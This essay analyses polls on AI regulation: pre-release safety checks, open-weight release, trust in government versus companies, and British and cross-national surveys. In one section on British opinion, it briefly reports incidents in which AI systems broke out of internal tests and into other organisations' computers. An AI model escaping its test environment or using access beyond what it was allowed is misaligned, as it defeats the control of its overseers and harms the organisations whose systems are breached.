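Democrats and Republicans differ very little on specific safeguards and much more on AI regulation in general. The June 2026 figures in the table come from Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

| Date | What respondents agreed with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
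| June 2026 | Companies must disclose safety-test results | 90% | 88% |
| June 2026 | Independent review before deployment | 91% | 87% |
| June 2026 | Federal power to block a system found to pose a risk | 83% | 80% |
| November 2025 | National safety standards before release | 87% | 82% |
| October 2026 | Stricter government regulation of AI | 80% | 61% |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

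The October figures come from a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on the 5th. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 covered it in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). "Stricter regulation" could mean any of the four powers, or none of them. In the same poll, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers and 56% supported limits on building data centres, so a voter who wants stricter rules may be thinking about jobs or electricity bills rather than model releases. Republicans also had a partisan reason to hesitate over stricter rules, because President Trump has promoted AI. While 57% of all voters thought his administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, only a third of Republicans did.

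People have less reason to answer along party lines when a question is about safety standards before release. Demand Progress found that Republicans worried more about the government regulating business too much than too little, by 61% to 25%, but on AI they worried more about too little regulation, by 62% to 24%. Most Republicans therefore seem to treat AI as an exception to their usual view of business regulation. In June, 83% of Democrats supported giving the federal government a power over releases, even though Trump headed it and it had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 a week earlier.

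Support for regulating AI in general is not new. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reported that 68% wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety in August 2025. Since then Americans have become uneasy about the technology itself. The table's figures on pace come from the research centre AP-NORC, which surveyed 2,140 adults on a randomly recruited panel between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In another Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm (Lange, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 2026). People this worried will tend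 to agree with almost any safeguard a pollster proposes, which is a reason not to read much into small differences in support between safeguards, even if the answers are sincere.

A poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). The word "bipartisan" probably raised support, and the finding doesn't show whether voters wanted the agency to be able to stop a release.

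### From "release" to "open release"

There is a good argument that someone who wants a check before a chatbot's release should want at least as strict a check before an open release, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

The argument can be made more exact. Let p be the chance that a new model is dangerous, q the chance that a check would catch it, and h the harm that a dangerous model does each month. Suppose that a closed release does harm for t months, until the developer withdraws it, and that the check costs society c in delay and lost benefits. The check is worth having if

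p × q × h × t > c

Harm from an open release lasts longer than harm from a closed one, and the cost of the check may also differ. Anyone who thinks the check is worth having for closed releases should think the same of open ones, as long as the cost of the check doesn't increase by a larger factor than the duration of the harm. Suppose a company would withdraw a dangerous chatbot after a month, but criminals would go on using copies of an open model for a year. The harm from the open model would last 12 times as long, so support for checking closed releases would imply support for checking open ones unless the check cost more than 12 times as much for an open release.

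This assumes that the monthly harm is the same for both. It could be lower for an open model if few people have the hardware to run it, or higher because users can train out the model's refusals. Americans seem to worry most about people misusing AI. Quinnipiac University found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. In Verasight's survey, 87% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would help someone develop biological or chemical weapons, and 90% about large cyberattacks on targets such as hospitals and power grids.

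The weak point is C, the downside of requiring the check for an open release, which may be far larger than respondents imagined. An evaluator who tests a closed service tests the model together with its refusals and the company's monitoring of users. For an open release, the evaluator has to assume that somebody will remove both. A model that passes as a closed service could therefore fail as an open release, and a strict standard might end open releases of the most powerful models. The public would then lose the research, cheaper products and privacy that openness makes possible. Respondents who agreed that companies should prove their systems safe had no reason to think of any of this.

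It is hard to predict how much Americans would change their minds if they considered the drawbacks of requiring approval. The only drawback mentioned in these questions was slower development. Quinnipiac included it and still found 86% in favour. In the Bullfinch survey, 76% wanted proof of safety, but only 54% preferred more government oversight with slower progress, while 23% preferred faster progress with less oversight. Both results suggest that a majority would stay in favour after hearing of a drawback, but many Americans evidently don't mind slower development, whereas a small business might mind a good deal if it lost access to a cheap model.

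Respondents were also not told who gains from a restriction. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought the regulations AI companies have proposed were meant mainly to benefit the companies by favouring "established players" and blocking competition. Only 9% thought they were meant mainly to protect the public. An approval rule for open weights would help companies that sell closed models by holding back their cheapest rivals. A voter who learned this could turn against the rule and still be just as worried about safety.

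Respondents who support a federal power to block releases presumably expect it to work, but it would work only on companies within US reach, such as one in California, and not on Moonshot in Beijing. If they knew this, some supporters would think the power pointless, and others would also want to restrict the use of foreign models. The common argument that domestic rules would let China win might persuade fewer people than its advocates hope, because 35% of Verasight's respondents were not at all concerned about falling behind China and only 25% were very concerned.

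Finally, the questions refer to "AI companies" and "developers of advanced AI systems", which will make people think of OpenAI or Google. When a model's weights are open, a university group or a hobbyist can also alter the model and publish the result. Whether each altered version should need approval is one of the harder questions in regulating open release, and public support for checking the largest companies doesn't help answer it.

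Most Americans would probably support some check before a large American company publishes the weights of its most powerful model. This is compatible with the 2023 poll in which only 47% of voters opposed open-sourcing such models, because a person can favour open models and still want the government to stop a dangerous one. But support for a check before open release could be well below 80%, and support for a rule that also covered small developers could be below half.

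A pollster could cheaply test whether support for requiring approval depends on how a model is released. Verasight randomly split its June sample in half and gave each half a different version of a question about transferring AI companies' stock to the public. Support was 69% when the proposal came from "a Senator" and 64% when it came from Bernie Sanders. Verasight could also have asked one half about approval for a model that people use through the company's own service, and the other half about approval for a model that anyone can download and the company can never withdraw. With about 845 people in each half and support near 80%, a difference of roughly 4.5 points would have been statistically significant.

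## Whom do Americans trust to decide?

Most Americans want someone outside the company to check an AI model before its release, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one. But two-thirds have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Pollsters have offered people many alternatives, from Congress to independent experts. None of the questions below mentions open release, and few mention release of any kind. Most are about who should regulate, oversee or run AI.

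### RAND's survey of institutions

In March and April 2025, the research institute RAND asked 2,000 American adults from its American Life Panel to choose among several kinds of organisation. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes the results. Respondents answered online, mostly on their phones, and RAND weighted the answers by age, sex, ethnicity, education, income and household size. RAND paid for the research from its own income and philanthropic gifts, according to its *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which covers other questions from the same survey.

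Most people wanted some oversight. Asked how important it is, on a scale from 0 to 10, to have a "responsible entity" monitor and oversee the most capable systems, 78% answered 6 or higher, including 48% who answered 10.

RAND then asked respondents whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. They could choose one of seven answers, shown in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above".

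"None of the above" was the most common answer, followed by the two kinds of partnership. Among people who chose something other than "None of the above", more than half chose a partnership. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

In their abstract, Sargent and colleagues call the partnerships "the preferred forms of governance" and don't mention the most common answer, "none of the above". They treat that answer as declining to respond. This is probably right for some respondents, since there was no "don't know" option. But the question was about trust, so a person who trusted nobody on the list would have chosen the same answer. People without an opinion might accept any reasonable authority, while people who distrust everyone listed might accept none of them.

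Support for public-private partnerships is also hard to interpret. They were more popular than either the government or companies alone. Perhaps people hoped that each partner would check the other, or perhaps they just liked the word "partnership". The question's wording left open who would prevail if the partners disagreed, which is the main thing to know about a release authority.

Sargent and colleagues also used a multinomial logit model to estimate how the choice varied with a person's other answers. People who rated monitoring as more important leaned away from private firms and towards the US government and, more strongly, a multinational partnership. The model has a coefficient *b* for each combination of a characteristic and an option. Each additional point on a rating scale multiplies the odds of choosing that option over "none of the above" by e^*b*, with the other characteristics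 held constant. For the importance of monitoring and a multinational partnership, *b* was 0.208, so each point raised the odds by about 23% (e^0.208 = 1.23), and going from 0 to 10 multiplied them by eight. The same ten-point increase tripled the odds of choosing the US government and cut the odds of choosing private firms by about 60%.

The pattern was different for concern about China. Compared with respondents who had no concern about Chinese leadership in AI, those with the highest concern had nearly four times the odds of choosing the US government and almost three times the odds of choosing private firms. Their odds of choosing either partnership were not clearly different. Politicians often discuss open release as part of a race with China, so a pollster who mentions China before asking who should decide on release may get more support for American institutions, including companies.

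To "manage and operate" a model is to run it, which is different from deciding whether to release it. The developer usually does both in a closed release, but anyone with the hardware can operate an openly released model. Sargent and colleagues discuss this possibility under the heading of minimal or no oversight, where start-ups and hobbyists could run powerful systems. Respondents saw only the words "no oversight necessary", so few of them probably thought of downloadable weights.

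### Experts, if they are on the list

RAND's list did not include independent experts. Anyone who preferred a group of university scientists had to choose "none of the above" or settle for another option. Other polls suggest that many people may have had that preference.

Gallup offered experts as an option in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 97% wanted some rules for AI safety. On who should write them, 54% chose the government, 53% wanted companies to write a shared set, and 16% thought each company should write its own. These figures add up to 123%, so people could evidently choose more than one answer, and at least 7% must have chosen both the government and a shared set written by companies.

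Respondents had a clearer preference on who should test AI systems before release, with 72% choosing independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. At least 20% must have chosen both experts and the government, since those two shares add up to 120%. This is one of the few questions here about release, but it is about release in general rather than open release, and about who should test systems rather than who should have the power to block them.

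Two later polls asked about trust more directly. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults in February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that the most trusted body on AI decisions was an independent scientific or ethics review board, but only 22% chose it. A quarter of respondents didn't know whom to trust. In October, Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 48% picked independent experts, more than any other option. An international organisation got 21%, and 17% trusted nobody on the list.

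| Date | What respondents chose | Independent experts | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Who should test AI before release, with several answers allowed | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| February 2026 | Whom they trusted most on AI decisions | 22% | 14% (the military) | 14% |
| October 2026 | The three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI | 48% | 33% (a new federal agency) | 21% |

The rows differ widely partly because the number of answers people could give varied. In October, a person's third choice counted as much as their first. The order of the answers is therefore more informative than the percentages, and independent experts came first every time.

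This preference predates ChatGPT. In a survey of 2,000 Americans, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found the most confidence in university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%), and less in technology companies other than Facebook. The military's high score shows that people can trust one part of the government much more than another. Fathom's *AI Governance* also puts independent experts and nonprofits ahead of government and industry, though Fathom has an interest in that result because it promotes independent verification of AI.

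"Independent experts" is an attractive option partly because it is vague. The pollsters did not ask who would appoint the experts, who would pay them or whether a company would have to obey them. Under the White House accord of September 2026, for instance, each company hires its own auditor. Some respondents who wanted independent experts would probably accept that, and others would think an auditor hired by the company is not independent.

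When the options are more concrete, opinion splits further. The nonprofit Just Capital surveyed 1,000 adults online on 18 August 2026 and found no consensus on who should monitor AI safety (*Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*). A federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) got 23%, a coalition of AI technology leaders 18%, an international board of industry experts 13%, and an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress 11%. Another 20% were not sure. (The write-up attributes the agency's lead to daily AI users, but this must be a mistake, because 29% of daily users chose the coalition of technology leaders.) An FDA-like agency is part of the government and employs experts, so it may appeal to people who would rather not choose between government and experts.

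### Which part of the government?

People distinguish between Congress, state governments and the president when asked who should oversee AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 15 December 2025. Interviewers reached most of them by phone, from a random sample of the national voter file. When asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About a tenth wanted no regulation.

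The industry's first place is only weak evidence against the polls in which companies did badly. Its four-point lead over Congress is within the margin of error for that gap, about ±4.5 points. The list also split the public sector into three options but kept the industry as one, and the three public bodies together got 61%, more than twice the industry's share. If Fox had asked people to choose between "government" and "the technology industry", the government would probably have won easily. The list also had no independent experts, so some people may have chosen the industry simply because they wanted someone who understands the technology.

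Polls of young people make this more plausible. In the Fox poll, younger voters leaned towards letting the industry monitor its own products. Eight months later, a CNBC and Generation Lab survey asked more than 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34 about nine technology executives. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 35% trusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella, the most trusted of the nine, and 69% distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman. Young people may have changed their minds between the two polls, but someone could also think that engineers should set the rules and still distrust their bosses.

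Morning Consult polled 1,978 registered voters in November 2025 for TechNet, a trade group for technology companies. In the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 49% thought that decisions about AI laws should come from Congress, 17% from the president and 14% from someone else, while 21% had no opinion. The question was about making laws, and the named options did not include an agency or a panel of experts.

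TechNet campaigns for a single national policy, and before this question respondents were given a long series of items on the drawbacks of leaving AI to the states. Those items raised support for a national policy only from 71% to 75%. They contained little that would favour Congress over the president, so the 32-point gap between the two is probably real.

Most people who approved of Trump's performance did not choose the president to decide. In the same poll, 44% approved of the job he was doing. Even if everyone who chose the president was in that group, at least 62% of the group gave another answer. Yet the president has been exercising this power. Since June 2026, his administration has withdrawn one company's model through export controls and approved another company's customers, without a new law from Congress.

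### Regulation by a government people distrust

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the clearest figures on distrust. Pew surveyed adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and compared the answers with those from 2024. The table shows the share of respondents who had "not too much" or no confidence, counting people who lean towards a party as members of it.

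| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Navigator Research found in October that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. It seems odd that so many want more regulation when about two-thirds expect the government to regulate AI badly.

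Pew asked whether the government would regulate AI *effectively*, which explains part of the oddity. Someone who thinks the rules will be too weak, or that Congress will never pass any, should answer no, but also has a reason to want more regulation. Pew's figure must include many people like this, as well as people who think officials are incompetent or corrupt, and the published answers don't separate the two groups.

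Whether people appear to distrust the government less than companies, as a popular explanation holds, depends on how the question is asked. Pew found that more people lacked confidence in the government (67%) than in companies (59%), but it asked about the government's effectiveness and companies' sense of responsibility. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) also gives little support to the idea that companies are uniquely distrusted. On balance, people trusted themselves, their families and their friends but distrusted every institution, and AI companies did not have the lowest score.

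Still, trust in AI companies is low. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, and 45% had none at all. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that 33% had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's interest, a smaller share than for the other groups in Pew's November survey. Anthropic, which has no reason to exaggerate distrust of AI companies, found in its own research that only 15% of Americans trusted them to decide how AI is developed and used.

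Questions like these measure general reputation. In a typical example from 13 November, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), YouGov asked about the leaders of "major AI companies" without mentioning any decision they might make. A respondent could give them a low rating because of Elon Musk's politics or the electricity bills near a data centre. It is better to ask people to choose between the government and a company on a particular question.

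In June 2026, about a week after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, Verasight asked people whether they had more trust in the government or in Anthropic to judge the model's safety. The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, so 68% of those who chose preferred the government. The question began "If you had to pick," but it also let people say they were not familiar enough with the situation, and 56% did. This is not very surprising, since only 51% of the sample had heard of Claude, Anthropic's best-known product.

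The government scores lower than companies in some separate ratings but higher in a direct comparison. Both results can be right, because trusting someone's ability is different from thinking they should have the final say. People may accept that a developer knows its model best and still not want it to decide whether its own model is released.

### The party in power

Trust in the government to regulate AI also depends on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, when Trump replaced Biden, the share of Democrats who lacked confidence in the government to do this rose by 20 points, while the share of Republicans who lacked it fell by 9. Republicans had been more sceptical than Democrats by 16 points, but Democrats are now more sceptical by 13. Opinion of companies moved in the same directions by smaller amounts, perhaps because several technology leaders had become close to Trump.

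This explains which party is more distrustful, but it can't explain most of the distrust. In 2024, 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in a government led by their own party, as did 61% of Republicans in 2026. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) found that distrust of large technology companies is also common in both parties.

Views about who should have authority are much less partisan than views about the current administration. Verasight found that 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans wanted the government to have the final say in safety disputes with AI companies. When the question named Anthropic, which was then in a public fight with the administration, Republicans chose the government by 38% to 9%. Democrats also preferred the government, but were less likely than Republicans to choose it. Democrats seem able to support giving a government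 this power while disliking the people who currently hold it.

The same distinction would explain why so many people want more regulation even though a majority disapproves of how Trump is handling AI, as Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports. A change of party would not resolve this distrust, because only slightly more respondents trusted Democrats than Republicans to handle AI, and many trusted neither party or were unsure.

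### When the company was the cautious one

The best evidence that the public doesn't prefer government control comes from an earlier dispute. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to grant the military broader access to its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic insisted that the military not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

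A Morning Consult survey for ITIF on 25 February found that 67% of adults, including 73% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans, thought technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on how people use their products, even if the government wants to use them differently. Asked to choose, 53% would let AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% would require them to give the military full access. The partisan gap was wider on this question, with 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans siding with the companies.

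ITIF's supporters include corporations, according to a note accompanying Castro's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), but a second pollster got a similar result. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters in March and found that a plurality favoured letting AI companies set limits on military use and nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. In the February survey, only 12% had heard a lot about the dispute, and 56% had heard little or nothing.

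These questions were about the use of a model that Anthropic had already released, not whether it should have been released. Even so, the answers are hard to reconcile with the June poll in which 49% wanted the government to have the final say on safety and only about 15% wanted the companies to. Partisanship doesn't explain the difference, because a majority of Democrats sided with companies in February and with the government in June, and Trump was president both times.

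A better explanation may be that people side with whoever wants more caution. In February, that was the company, which wanted to keep its model away from weapons and surveillance. In June, a question about "safety" disputes would have made people think of a government trying to restrain a company. If this is right, many Americans want both the developer and the government to be able to say no.

This view makes sense even for someone who trusts the government less than the developer. Suppose a developer would hold back 60 of every 100 dangerous models, and a mediocre agency would catch only 30% of the ones the developer missed. Adding the agency's check would cut the number of dangerous models released from 40 to 28, even though the agency is worse at the job than the developer. It might also block some safe models by mistake. A distrusted government would then be worth having as a second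 check, but not as the only one. This might also be why partnerships did well in RAND's survey, and why Gallup found majorities both for rules written by the government and for rules written by companies together. That explanation is a guess, because no pollster has tested it directly.

The February result also bears on open release, although respondents weren't asked about it. Anthropic could hold to its conditions because the military depended on the company for access. A developer that publishes its weights can write the same conditions into a licence, but it can't cut off a user who ignores them. People who want companies to limit the use of their models should therefore have some doubts about open release.

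### The fear of censorship

A second check is not worth having if the government would use it to punish its critics. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which campaigns for free speech, has polled on this risk twice. FIRE's *People want AI regulation* reports that in May 2025, 69% of respondents were at least moderately worried that rules on AI could help the government stop people from criticising politicians in office. In January 2026, FIRE surveyed 1,000 Americans through a research laboratory at Dartmouth College. According to *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), 72% were at least somewhat concerned that laws restricting AI-generated content could suppress such criticism, and 41% were very or extremely concerned.

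In an essay on the May poll, the head of a free-speech think tank concludes that "the public appears willing to empower those they distrust most". The polls partly support this. If 72% of Americans fear this kind of abuse and 80% would let the government block risky AI systems, at least 52% must hold both views, assuming the two samples represent the same public. But FIRE asked only whether people were concerned, so respondents didn't have to weigh that concern against anything else. When the May poll included a trade-off, the result was much closer, with 47% giving priority to free speech in politics and 41% to protecting people from misinformation.

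FIRE was also asking about laws on what people may create with AI, such as fake videos of politicians. A person could oppose those laws and still want the government to stop the release of a model that helps people make biological weapons. But if the criteria for release are vague, the power to block releases could also be used to restrict speech, because officials could block a model for giving answers they dislike and call it a safety problem. Someone who worries about this might want a court or an expert panel to decide, or want the law to list the dangers that justify blocking a release.

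They might also want some capable models to be openly released, since no later administration could recall the copies or change how they answer. This makes a dangerous open release very hard to deal with, but it would also protect people if they had good reason to fear their government.

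## How do answers differ in Britain and other countries?

Britons answer much as Americans do. Large majorities want somebody to check AI models before release, and most people distrust both the government and the companies. None of the questions below mentions publishing a model's weights. The British questions are about release in general or AI products already in use, and the most careful international study is about regulating AI at work, in policing and in war.

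### Proof of safety before release

The British poll closest to the question of release was conducted by YouGov for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for restrictions on the most powerful AI. It surveyed 2,344 adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025, with a margin of error of about ±2 points. According to Time's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. In the American Bullfinch survey, 76% supported nearly the same idea. The two surveys had different sponsors and surrounding questions, so the 11-point difference may have nothing to do with nationality.

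The 87% may not be about release. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports the same percentage as support for "a safety regime for AI development", which could cover a model that its developer never releases. That summary briefly describes the poll questions but does not give their wording. Neither ControlAI nor Time mentions who would judge the proof, or whether respondents read about any drawback.

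Other items in the poll were more specific about who would act. Mandatory testing of advanced models by the government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had 82% support. According to Time, the institute was then testing companies' models before release but could not order changes or declare a model too dangerous to release. Mandatory testing would have guaranteed it access to the models without giving it either power. Making the institute a regulator, which the Labour Party had promised before the 2024 election, had 74% support. That could let the institute decide whether models are released, depending on the powers the law gave it.

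A licensing regime was the proposal most like pre-release approval, and 71% of respondents supported it. Since 87% supported requiring proof of safety, at least 16% supported that requirement but not licensing. This is a little odd, because somebody has to accept or reject the proof. The word "licensing" may have put these respondents off by suggesting paperwork, or they may have expected a court to examine the proof after something went wrong.

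Support also fell to 60% for outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" models. The poll was hardly neutral, since ControlAI wanted all these measures. But respondents evidently distinguished between them rather than agreeing with whatever they read.

Only 9% trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation. The other 91% presumably included some people with no opinion as well as those who distrusted them. The question was about executives' part in a policy debate, where they have an obvious interest in weaker rules, not about their companies' ability to judge a model.

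### Britons on rogue AI

In August 2026, YouGov ran its own poll after reports that AI systems had broken out of internal tests and into the computers of other organisations, including Hugging Face. It asked what rules should be in place to prevent this. Of those polled, 64% chose legal liability for companies, 61% stricter government regulation of testing practices, 42% independent audits before deployment, and 24% industry self-regulation. People could evidently choose several options, since the shares add up to well over 100%.

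Part of the gap between 42% here and 87% in the ControlAI poll must come from the format, because people ticking items on a list choose each one less often than people asked about it alone. The subject also matters. These systems caused trouble during testing, so an audit before deployment might have come too late. A respondent who saw this could leave audits unticked and still want one before every release. The 61% wanted the government to regulate how companies test their models, but they weren't asked whether it should decide which models are released.

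YouGov also asked who was most responsible for such incidents. Most respondents (56%) chose the company that "built and deployed" the system, while 14% chose individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government and 7% the company whose systems were breached. With an open release, the builder and the deployer can be different companies. Moonshot built Kimi K3, but a hosting company in another country may deploy it, perhaps after a third party has altered it. Many of the 56% would probably still blame the builder if it had published a dangerous model, and others would blame whoever ran it. For the same reason, the popular idea of making companies liable for damage caused by "their" AI systems is harder to apply to open models.

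### An independent regulator

Like Americans, the British distrust the government slightly more than the companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI and argues for binding regulation, polled 1,928 British adults in late 2025. According to *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025), 59% did not trust the government, while 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public's interest. Pew found the same eight-point difference in the United States, though its questions were somewhat different. The institute also found that 84% feared the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies before the public interest when regulating AI.

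Yet CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Since 59% distrusted the government, at least 48% must have held both views (89 + 59 − 100). These views are easier to reconcile in Britain because Parliament has created many regulators that ministers do not run from day to day, such as Ofcom for broadcasting, so respondents had familiar examples of public bodies at some distance from the government. They may have overestimated that distance, since ministers usually appoint a regulator's chair and can ask Parliament to change its powers.

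An earlier and larger survey, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, covered 3,513 UK residents from a panel that the research organisation NatCen recruits at random. Nearly nine in ten thought it important that the government or regulators be able to halt the use of AI products that pose a risk of serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*. A power to withdraw products already in use suits closed releases much better than open ones. Supporters who learned that might conclude that the regulator needs to act before open releases, or might accept a weaker power in order to allow them.

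*7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) reports that 72% of people would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulations, up from 62% in the previous survey. NatCen describes the 72% as the share who support laws regulating AI, which is different because people can support a law and still be uneasy, or feel reassured by a law they consider unnecessary. NatCen also found that 58% wanted an independent regulator to ensure that AI is used safely. Adults under 45 leaned towards oversight by companies, while those aged 55 and over leaned towards the government or an independent regulator. Younger voters in the American Fox News poll also leaned towards oversight by companies.

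More recent polls give little sign that Britons have changed their minds. In December 2025, 78% wanted the AI Security Institute or a similar body to have real powers, according to Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, a study that ends in an appeal for regulation. That is close to the 74% who supported making the institute a regulator 11 months earlier. In a poll for the Internet Watch Foundation, which campaigns against child sexual abuse images, four in five wanted mandatory testing for harms before AI products are released (Figueiredo (2026), in *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows*, describes the results). Opinion of the companies is poor, but it could be worse. Most Britons view AI firms negatively, though they dislike tobacco and gambling firms far more, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

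### Nine countries in 2023

The British government commissioned a survey of nine countries before it hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023. The polling company Deltapoll interviewed between 1,090 and 1,164 adults in each country online from 9 to 13 October. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* reports that most people in every country agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to ensure it is safe, from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore.

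Support was lower for having a government-backed safety institute evaluate powerful AI, ranging from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy. In Britain it was 62%, 14 points lower than support for evaluation by independent experts. This fits the later American polls, in which experts ranked above every part of the government. The survey's sponsor had an interest in this result because the British government was about to set up such an institute. People can support such a body without having heard of it. In January 2026, only 9% of Australians surveyed had heard of either their country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan (Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026)).

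These results predate nearly all of the models and incidents that people have since read about, and the questions were about testing AI, not blocking it. A country's optimism about AI was a poor guide to whether its people wanted someone to test it. In Singapore and Italy, more people thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks than the reverse, yet Singapore tied for the most support for expert testing and Italy had the most for a government-backed institute. In Japan, more people thought the risks were greater, but support for both was the lowest.

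The difference between Japan and the other countries may partly reflect how people use survey scales. On many subjects, Japanese respondents tend to choose middle answers more often than others do. The percentage of people who "agree" therefore depends on both their opinions and their answering habits, and pollsters can't separate the two by asking the same question in more countries.

### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

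A forced choice avoids much of this problem, because people who like both options or neither still have to pick one. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used such choices to compare opinion in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults from its online panels in December 2025, including at least 2,000 in each country.

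Their method was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal for regulating AI had three features:

- its purpose, which was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation in AI
- who would develop the rules, either government authorities or technology firms
- the level at which the rules would apply, national or international

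Each feature had two versions, which made eight possible proposals. Respondents saw two proposals side by side, picked the one they preferred, and rated each from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Each person did this nine times, three each for AI in the workplace, policing and war. A short text before each group of three described the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

Someone who prefers national safety rules written by the government to international innovation rules written by companies may care about any of the three features. But a computer combined the features at random, so safety proposals were national as often as international, and written by governments as often as by companies. Across 128,000 proposals of each kind, those other features cancel out. If people still chose the safety proposals more often, safety must be the reason.

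The marginal mean measures this. It is the share of proposals with a given feature that people chose, averaged over all the combinations of the other features. For safety, it is

times people chose a safety proposal / times they saw one

after weighting. People choose exactly one of each pair, so a feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50%. In the experiment, safety had about 56% and innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 points. Rules by government authorities had about 51.4% and rules by companies 48.6%. That gap of just under 3 points is about a quarter as large. International rules led national ones by almost exactly the same amount.

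The gap of 12 points makes the preference for safety look weaker than it was. In some pairs, both proposals were for safety or both were for innovation, so the respondent had no choice on that point. The survey never showed two identical proposals, which left seven possible partners for each one, and three of the seven had the same purpose. When both proposals were for safety, one of them won and one lost, for an average of 50%. If *p* is the share who chose safety when the alternative was innovation, then

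56.3% = (3/7 × 50%) + (4/7 × *p*)

and *p* is about 61%. The same calculation puts the government ahead of companies by only about 52.5% to 47.5% when people had to choose between them.

This result is surprisingly close, given how badly companies do in most polls. One reason is that Lundgren and Tallberg asked who would develop the rules. People may accept rules that companies write, especially for safety, but object to companies deciding whether their own models are safe. Careless answers also pull every result towards 50%. About 39% of respondents failed a test of whether they were reading the questions to the end, though the test was demanding and excluding those respondents changed the results little.

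The preference for government also depended on how far people had got in the survey. Compared with the first group of choices, it was 4 points stronger in the second and 3 points stronger in the third. Since the overall gap was under 3 points, the preference in the first group must have been only about half a point. People preferred safety from the beginning, but they seem to have started to care who writes the rules, or to notice that feature at all, only after making several choices.

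### How the seven countries differ

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose proposals with the first feature named than proposals with the second. A minus sign means they chose the second more often. "Unclear" marks a gap that could be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
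| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
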